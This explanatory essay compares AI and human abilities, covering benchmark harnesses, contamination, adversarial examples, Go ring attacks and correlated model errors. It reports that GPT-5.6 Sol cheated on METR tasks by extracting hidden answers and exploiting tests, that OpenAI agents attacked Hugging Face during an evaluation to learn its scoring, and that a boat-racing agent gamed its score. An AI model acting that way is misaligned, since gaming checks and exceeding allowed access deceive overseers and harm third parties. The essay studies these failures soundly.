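The most damaging result for practical purposes comes from *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). They gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, then looked at how the models behaved in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases models with better scores behaved worse. As in the bar exam example, a test score may not predict what a model does outside the test.

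### The model and its harness

A fair comparison also requires similar test conditions, which for an agent include the harness. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

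| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points. Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

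OpenAI had already described the likely cause for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

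ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across models, because models from every company get the same minimal interface. Astra's 62.7% should therefore be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead.

The Standard harness is less clearly the right choice for comparing models with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and the Provider Adapter gives a model something closer to that kind of memory.

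### How cheating is counted

Scoring rules can change a result as much as the harness does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others its submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

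METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains for the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

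Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR thinks prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. Two equally skilled models could therefore get different time horizons because one cheats more often.

### Training on test material

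A model can also do well because it saw the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Kearns notes that such a model can get an unrealistically high score by remembering answers. In the equation, contamination raises the intercept by a different amount for each model.

The simplest way to guard against models having learned a test's questions in training is to use new questions. One of Peereboom and colleagues' questionnaires appeared in December 2021, three months after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so neither model could have learned its questions. The models' answers to it showed no underlying factors.

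Researchers can also rebuild an old test from scratch. Sühr and colleagues (2025) describe a 2019 study that did this for two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not, which suggests that a ranking can survive even when the scores are unreliable. But Sühr and colleagues note that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Companies train their language models on different data, and people learn from other sources, so this stability may not extend to comparisons among them.

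Another method is to train every model on the same kind of task before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders cannot easily do this with closed models.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In 2019, François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, proposed a more radical solution. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. By his definition, if two systems become equally good at a new game, the one that knew less to begin with and needed less practice is more intelligent.

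ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require only basic knowledge, and the score depends on how many actions a player takes. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

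ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Counting actions covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures experience within the game but not what the player knew beforehand. Outsiders can't tell how many similar puzzles were in Astra's training, and adults also bring years of experience to a new game. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it learns new games quickly, but it doesn't show that it needed less experience overall. ARC Prize says the result does not prove Astra is AGI.

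### Measuring generality instead

In *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They argue that scores on intelligence benchmarks such as ARC-AGI are poor predictors of which models people prefer or which do well on practical tasks. In their view, evaluation needs only a measure of how widely a system succeeds, without a fixed list of important tasks or a hidden property called intelligence.

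One of their two definitions of generality is a system's average performance over a range of tasks. This definition requires a "diverse and representative sample" of tasks, so it faces Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that no choice of tasks and weights is privileged.

Two systems with the same average may also fail on different tasks, one only on trivial ones and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues' other definition therefore uses a curve that shows the success rate ψ at each level of difficulty h:

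spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / spread

Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate. A system that solves the easier tasks and then fails abruptly has a small spread, and Dhar and colleagues call it general.

Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. Their squared spreads are 2³/12 = 0.67 and 10³/12 = 83.3, which give generalities of 1.22 and 0.11. The formula therefore rates the weaker system as eleven times as general, although the stronger one solves every task the weaker one does and more. The measure is misleading without a separate figure for how hard a task the system can handle.

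### Comparing a Go program with a language model

A Go program can only play Go. A language model can play too if someone describes the board in text, but a match between them would show only which is better at Go. Comparing each system with people in its own field would not show that the two have the same amount of any ability, even if the program beat 99% of Go players and the model beat 99% of lawyers.

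The success curve that Dhar and colleagues use allows a more modest comparison. If researchers rated Go problems and legal problems by how long a skilled person needs to solve them, they could check whether each system fails mainly on the long ones or also on many short ones. This would show which system's failures are easier to anticipate, but not which system is more intelligent.

Comparative psychologists have a useful method for a related problem. A fish may learn more slowly than a rat because it is less hungry or cares less about the reward, and nobody can make the two animals equally hungry. In the 1960s, M. E. Bitterman therefore recommended varying hunger and reward widely for each species and checking whether the difference in learning persists.

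Researchers can vary harnesses in the same way. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% with the Standard harness, and by over 98% to 38.3% when both systems kept their reasoning, although the second pair of scores comes from different sets of games. Astra therefore seems to lead whichever harness is used, by a margin that seems to vary with the harness.

### What would establish comparability

To show that people and models differ in the same underlying ability, researchers would first have to find the same structure in both groups' answers, then show that the loadings and intercepts are equal in both groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that a difference between the groups' scores can't be interpreted before this second step (or an equivalent one for answers on a short rating scale).

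These checks require a sample from each group. Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be when so many are closely related. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on one year's models may not work for the next year's.

A law firm could make do with less. Researchers could give lawyers and models a new bar exam, running the models in the harness the firm would use, and have both do a sample of real legal work that includes finding and citing cases. If models did this work as well as lawyers with the same exam score, the firm could interpret the score the same way for both. If they did worse, the exam might still help rank models, but the firm would need separate evidence of how well a model with a given score does legal work.

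## The errors that different designs make

People often call errors such as a language model's invented court cases incomprehensible, a word that can mean three different things:

- An error is unpredictable if people who know the system's record couldn't have said beforehand where it would go wrong.
- An error is inexplicable if nobody can work out afterwards why it happened.
- An error is hidden if the people relying on the system see no sign of it when it happens.

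An error can have one of these properties without the others. Lawyers can now predict that language models will sometimes invent cases, but a judge still can't spot an invented case without looking it up. When an image classifier calls a dog an ostrich, anyone who sees the picture can tell the label is wrong, even if no engineer can explain the error.

Human errors are usually easier to explain than those of AI systems. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015) notes that people sometimes see Jesus in their toast, and that others understand the mistake because they have the same kind of visual system.

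### Image classifiers

Researchers slightly changed the pixels of a dog photograph, and a neural network then labelled it an ostrich. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system err. Nautilus also describes a network that labelled a pattern of wavy lines a starfish with at least 99.6% confidence. When the co-founder of an AI company pointed his phone at the pattern, an unrelated app labelled it a starfish too.

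Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Suppose that the score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of these values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, and lowers each value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only 0.00004, but they all push it in the same direction:

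change in score = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9

If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a rise of 5.9 takes "ostrich" from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically adding up to √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, which leaves the probability at about 5%. This is why a little camera noise rarely makes a classifier mislabel an image, but a calculated change does.

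Many real classifiers behave almost like weighted sums when the changes to the input are very small. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015. It shows how small changes add up, but not why a classifier gives any weight to patterns that people can't see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these patterns are useful evidence. They define a feature f as any number that one can calculate from a picture x, such as how furry it looks. With two possible labels, y is 1 for one of them and −1 for the other. After shifting f so that its average is 0:

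- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0, so that the feature tends to point to the right label.
- f is robust if this average stays above 0 even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every picture.

Ears are probably a robust feature of cats, because a tiny change can't remove them. A faint texture might be useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being right, whichever kind of feature it uses.

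Ilyas and colleagues tested whether useful features of the fragile kind exist:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a label at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat.
3. They stored it with the label "cat", so that a person would see a dog with the wrong label.
4. They trained a new classifier on such pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

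The new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary pictures right on CIFAR-10, a set with ten kinds of object, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% from guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% after normal training. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it would have learned almost nothing about real cats.

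With random labels, a classifier could still learn from features that people can see, because an alteration might slightly strengthen one. In a harder version, every dog got the same wrong label, every cat got another, and so on, so a classifier that relied on visible features would learn to call real dogs by the wrong name. The new classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to identify objects in ordinary pictures. Classifiers trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns, which explains why one adversarial example often fools several of them.

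The experiment is strong evidence for one cause, but there are others. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without using any such pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another.

These errors can therefore be partly explained, and they are more predictable than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that in one study, people who guessed which label a machine would choose did well above chance on most of the adversarial images. The errors go unnoticed only if nobody looks at the images, which is usually the case when a classifier sorts millions of them.

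Developers can make a classifier harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, but this takes a lot of computation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs. No general solution seems to have appeared since.

### Game-playing programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs train against an opponent that is trying to win, which might be expected to make them safer. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

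Researchers trained opponents on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't see the network's internal values. The first opponent won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

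The second opponent exploits a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. With a search of 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this opponent. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

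Amateurs easily beat the opponent at Go. Its method is simple enough for a person to copy, and the first to do so, a Go expert on the research team, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer suggested that its network estimates whether a group is safe using a local calculation that fails on large groups. He attributed this to the network's convolutional design, which builds up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It had the same weakness, so they consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself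 rarely faces strategies built around ring-shaped groups, so a faulty rule of thumb about them rarely makes it lose.

Researchers have tried several repairs, and each time trained a new opponent to find out whether the repair held:

| Repair | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training (2023 version) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of these positions (2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
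| Nine rounds of training a defender and an attacker in turn | 65,536 | 42% |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs that used special training worked well against opponents the program had already met. For example, the old opponent lost all 50 games against one repaired version of KataGo. But new opponents beat the repaired versions with slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle than the original. In the third row, training the final opponent took only 26% of the computation spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a full defence, because defending against any one known attack takes little computation.

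KataGo also has an unrelated weakness. It gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. An opponent that exploits this won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these attacks, convincingly suggests that the network learned to ignore the rule because it makes no difference in well over 99% of positions. Changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions.

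KataGo's weakness to rings is now predictable, though few people knew of it before 2022 and the explanation is incomplete. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until just before the capture, but a careful human player can see it earlier. The win rates come from versions from 2024 or earlier and may not apply to KataGo in late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a fix that has held up against newly trained opponents.

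### Scoring models

An error in a scoring model can be much harder to see, because the output is only a number. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), describes the best-known case. In the 1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

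In reality, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers concluded that the neural network must have learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice. They judged the network too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method.

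Testing on old records doesn't expose this error, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that pneumonia kills 10% of ordinary patients. It would kill 20% of patients with asthma if they received the same care, but intensive care reduces this to 5%. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma matches their death rate in the old records, including any records that the researchers set aside for testing. But the prediction is accurate only if these patients still receive intensive care. If the hospital uses it to send them home instead, at least 20% of them could die.

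A doctor who knew how the hospitals treated asthma could have predicted this error. But it is hard to spot in the output, because a wrong risk of 5% looks just like a correct one. The researchers found it only because one of their methods happened to be readable. Caruana and colleagues later used a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each fact about the patient. This model showed the asthma pattern too, and an expert could remove the asthma contribution without rebuilding the rest.

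A program that graded essays for the Educational Testing Service, an American exam provider, made a different kind of error in 2012. According to Nautilus, it gave a perfect score to a nonsensical essay by Les Perelman, a writing teacher who set out to fool it. The essay uses long words and correct sentences to blame high college costs on "excessive pay for teaching assistants". These features usually go with good writing, so a program trained to match human grades can learn to reward them instead of the argument. A person reading the essay would see the error, but automatic grading is meant to make that reading unnecessary.

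Newer methods don't remove the asthma problem, because the misleading pattern is in the records. It can arise wherever past decisions influenced the outcomes that a model learns from. For example, a bank that watched its riskiest borrowers more closely might have records in which they default less often than other borrowers.

### Language models

Some errors of language models come from the form in which they receive text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. GPT-4's software, for example, divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model gets three numbers and no letters, so it can spell a token only if it has learned the spelling from other text. In 2024, many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three.

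Tokens are clearly part of the reason models miscount letters, because putting spaces between the letters usually helps. There may be other causes, since some models could spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The error is easy to predict for anyone who knows about tokens, and easy to check by counting. Models that reason before answering can first write the word out letter by letter, and the problem seems largely solved for single words.

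Errors on the car-wash question of February 2026 have a less obvious cause. The question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. R&D World reports that the company Opper asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 answered "walk". Only five were right every time Opper repeated it.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the short distance biases models towards the wrong answer. They first reported that, in six open models, the distance affected the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. They got these figures by replacing the distance or the goal with text that contradicted it. When they used neutral text instead, the range was 1.2 to 19, so in the revised version they treat the comparison as only a rough indication.

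The revised version relies on a better experiment with seven open models. It varies the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculates

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A score above 0 means that the model prefers walking. The models also answer a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that applied the requirement properly would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so its curve would never rise above 0. In every model, the car-wash curve is lower than the coffee-shop curve but has almost the same shape, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97. The requirement makes driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, which at short distances is too little to outweigh the preference for walking. Six of the models recommend walking at short distances and switch to driving at some distance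 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommends driving to the car wash at every distance, but its curve has the same shape as the others, which a single correct answer would not have shown. It only weakly prefers walking even when the trip is for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9. Changing the errand to washing the car lowers the score by about 2.5 on average, to roughly −1.6, which makes "drive" five times as likely as "walk".

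For this reason, Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small change removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch or a lamp. They gave the pairs to ten models in their July 2026 versions and calculated

selectivity = share of cautious answers when the requirement applies − share when it doesn't

A model that always gives the cautious answer has a selectivity of 0. GPT-5.4 gave it 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied one in 18% of the cases where there was none, so its selectivity was 0.82. Human raters reached 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better. The human figure is somewhat too high because the raters' agreement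 was also used to choose which questions to keep.

The original failure persists in questions where an object has to be present. When the requirement applied, the ten models answered an average of 73% of these questions correctly, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Prompting models to reason more carefully hardly helped. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it was no better at identifying real requirements and applied nonexistent ones 5 percentage points more often. They didn't test the GPT-6 models or the Claude 5 generation, so the newest systems may do better.

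What happens inside the models is unclear. *BrainBench* (2026) found an average accuracy of 40% on puzzles of this type and suggests that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to activate it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) takes a similar view. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation but can't confirm it because they concern only the models' answers.

The type of error is now predictable, although nobody can say which questions a given model will get wrong. People can easily spot the error in the car-wash case because they know what a car wash is for. But a model might also recommend the nearest pharmacy when that pharmacy can't fill the prescription, and the customer would find out only on arrival.

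Models that accept images also make visual errors. R&D World, citing Stanford's *2026 AI Index*, reports that the best model on ClockBench read 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. Another system had by then won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One possible reason for the errors is that reading a clock requires telling the hands apart, judging two angles and combining them, and a mistake at any step gives a wrong time. Another is that advertisers tend to photograph clocks at about ten past ten, so the training images may show that time too often. Neither explanation is well established. The ClockBench result is older than the current leading models, which score above 96% on Humanity's First Exam. That exam includes some questions about images, so the scores suggest that these models recognise simple things better, but it doesn't test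 clock reading.

How easily a user can spot an error also depends on the situation. In a related case, a man asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The man knew at once that the answer was wrong because only seconds had passed, but someone who had really run a mile might have believed it.

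### Agents

An agent built on a language model can make any of these errors, and it also has to avoid them for longer. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the task, then

chance of finishing n steps = p^n

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 90% chance of finishing ten steps but only a 37% chance of finishing 100. If it notices and corrects four out of five mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 82%.

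The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's early mistakes become part of what it reads later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business over long periods. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, failed to restock the machine and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee of $2, the model tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The report looks strange in isolation, but it follows from the model's earlier steps.

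That model is old, but the *2026 AI Index* reports that AI systems still have difficulty with long tasks. On PaperArena, which consists of questions about research papers, the best system got 38.8% and experts with doctorates got 83.5%. The best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers. These results are consistent with errors building up, but they don't establish it, because some individual steps are also very hard.

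Agents can also pursue a high score instead of the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned a boat-racing game called CoastRunners from its score alone. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without completing the race.

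GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks probably has a similar cause. Developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, and a trick that passes earns the same reward as honest work. But METR thinks the wording of tasks also matters, so training may not be the whole explanation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

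People can often explain both kinds of error afterwards by reading the agent's record of its actions. Until someone does, the errors can stay hidden. Cheating is harder to notice than an ordinary failure because it produces a high score.

### What the designs share

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how an impressive system can fail at something trivial, using a model whose training data are completely known. In the 15 puzzle, numbered tiles slide around a four-by-four grid and must be put in order. Bhatia trained a small language model on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, but it failed on a board one move from being solved and on a board already in order, where it only had to stop. It assigned probabilities of over 97% to its first wrong moves.

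Scrambling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would contain 0.3 of them on average. The model had learned what works on well-scrambled boards, and nothing in its training had penalised it for doing the same on easy ones. People learn the puzzle in the opposite order, starting with nearly finished boards. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and the model's failure on easy boards is a small example.

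Most of the other errors also come from relying on a cue that worked in training but fails elsewhere. Faint patterns identify objects until someone alters those patterns, a group of stones that looks safe in Go nearly always is, and walking is usually the best way to cover 50 metres. Errors in counting letters occur because the tokens leave out information that the task requires. Errors can also build up over a long task without a misleading cue, because a small failure rate at each step is enough.

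The errors are incomprehensible in different ways:

| Error | Can people predict it? | Can they explain it? | Is it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Sometimes | Partly | If nobody looks at the picture |
| Rings in Go | Yes, since 2022 | Partly | From KataGo, but not from a careful player |
| Asthma and pneumonia | With knowledge of the hospital | Yes | Yes |
| Counting letters | Yes | Mostly | If nobody counts |
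| Car wash | The type, but not each case | Partly | From people who don't know the place |
| Reading clocks | Roughly how often | Not yet | If nobody checks the clock |
| Errors in long tasks | Roughly how often | Often | Often until the end |
| Cheating on the score | The type, but not each case | Mostly | Until someone reads the record |

The cues also differ in how removing them would affect performance. Without the asthma pattern, the pneumonia model would give safer advice. But the faint patterns in pictures are real evidence, and Ilyas and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical setting that preventing a classifier from using such evidence can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A developer may then have to choose between more errors in normal use and more errors under attack.

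That choice depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to attack. Someone has to calculate an adversarial image or plan a ring of stones in Go, so such errors can stay rare for years and then become common once the method is public. The pneumonia model's error required no attacker, and the model would have underestimated the danger to patients with asthma from the first day a hospital used it to decide whom to admit.

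## Whether different systems fail on the same cases

The Go programs that Tseng and colleagues tested lost to ring attacks whether they used a convolutional network or a vision transformer. A second system is a useful check only if it fails on different cases, so using one of these programs to check the other would probably have missed the danger.

Suppose two systems read the same X-rays and each misreads 10% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both misread only 1% of the X-rays, and comparing their answers reveals 90% of the first system's errors. If they misread the same X-rays, the comparison reveals none.

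### Measuring error consistency

Two accurate systems agree often simply because both are usually right. Error consistency is how far two systems err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa (κ), which uses only whether each system got each case right:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

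Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If both are 90%, the expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the systems agree in 94% of cases, κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. Unrelated errors give a κ of 0, and errors on exactly the same cases give 1. In this example, both systems are wrong on 7 cases in 100 and each is wrong alone on 3, so comparing the two systems reveals only 3 of the first one's 10 errors.

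Kappa counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one system calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a variant that compares the answers themselves.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when one system is nearly perfect. A model that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time can agree on at most 81% of cases. They would agree on 79.4% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.08, even if the person makes every error the model makes. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A low κ for an excellent model is therefore poor evidence that its errors differ from people's.

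### Image classifiers and people

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures were hard because they showed only outlines or silhouettes, or combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between people but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. For CORnet-S, a network inspired by the primate visual system, κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest value in the study, 0.793, was between two networks with 121 and 18 layers. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining several such networks may help less than people hope. However, all the networks had learned from the same photographs,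 so the experiment can't show whether their similarity comes from their design or their data.

The results for vision transformers are less clear. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found that, measured by kappa, transformers' errors resembled people's more than a ResNet's did. But the ResNet was closer to people in which categories it mistook for which others. A transformer may therefore fail on the same pictures that people do but give different wrong answers.

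Later work suggests that the gap with people has narrowed but not closed. In *LAION-C* (2025), κ between newer vision models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people, though individual pairs range from 0.150 to 0.812. These studies used different pictures, so their values aren't strictly comparable. Models that handle both images and text show a similar gap in reading charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that, on six tests, every model's errors matched people's much less closely than the errors of one half of the human sample matched those of the other half.

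### Shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
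| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2 points for having the same maker. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

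The random baseline is too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If most questions had one tempting wrong option, two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong option on more than a third of the questions they both missed.

A study of forecasting has a more serious problem with its baseline. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and he concluded that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the outcome is the same for every model, subtracting it is enough to make the errors correlate.

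Suppose that half the events happen and that two forecasters pick numbers unrelated to the outcomes or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, which gives

correlation of errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore score higher than the three models did. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

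### Majority votes

If models erred independently, a vote would correct most of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models averaged about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. The models' actual vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure overstates their agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed.

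At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question has four options, so if all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15). The 98.4% is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar shortfall with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer.

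| Test | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
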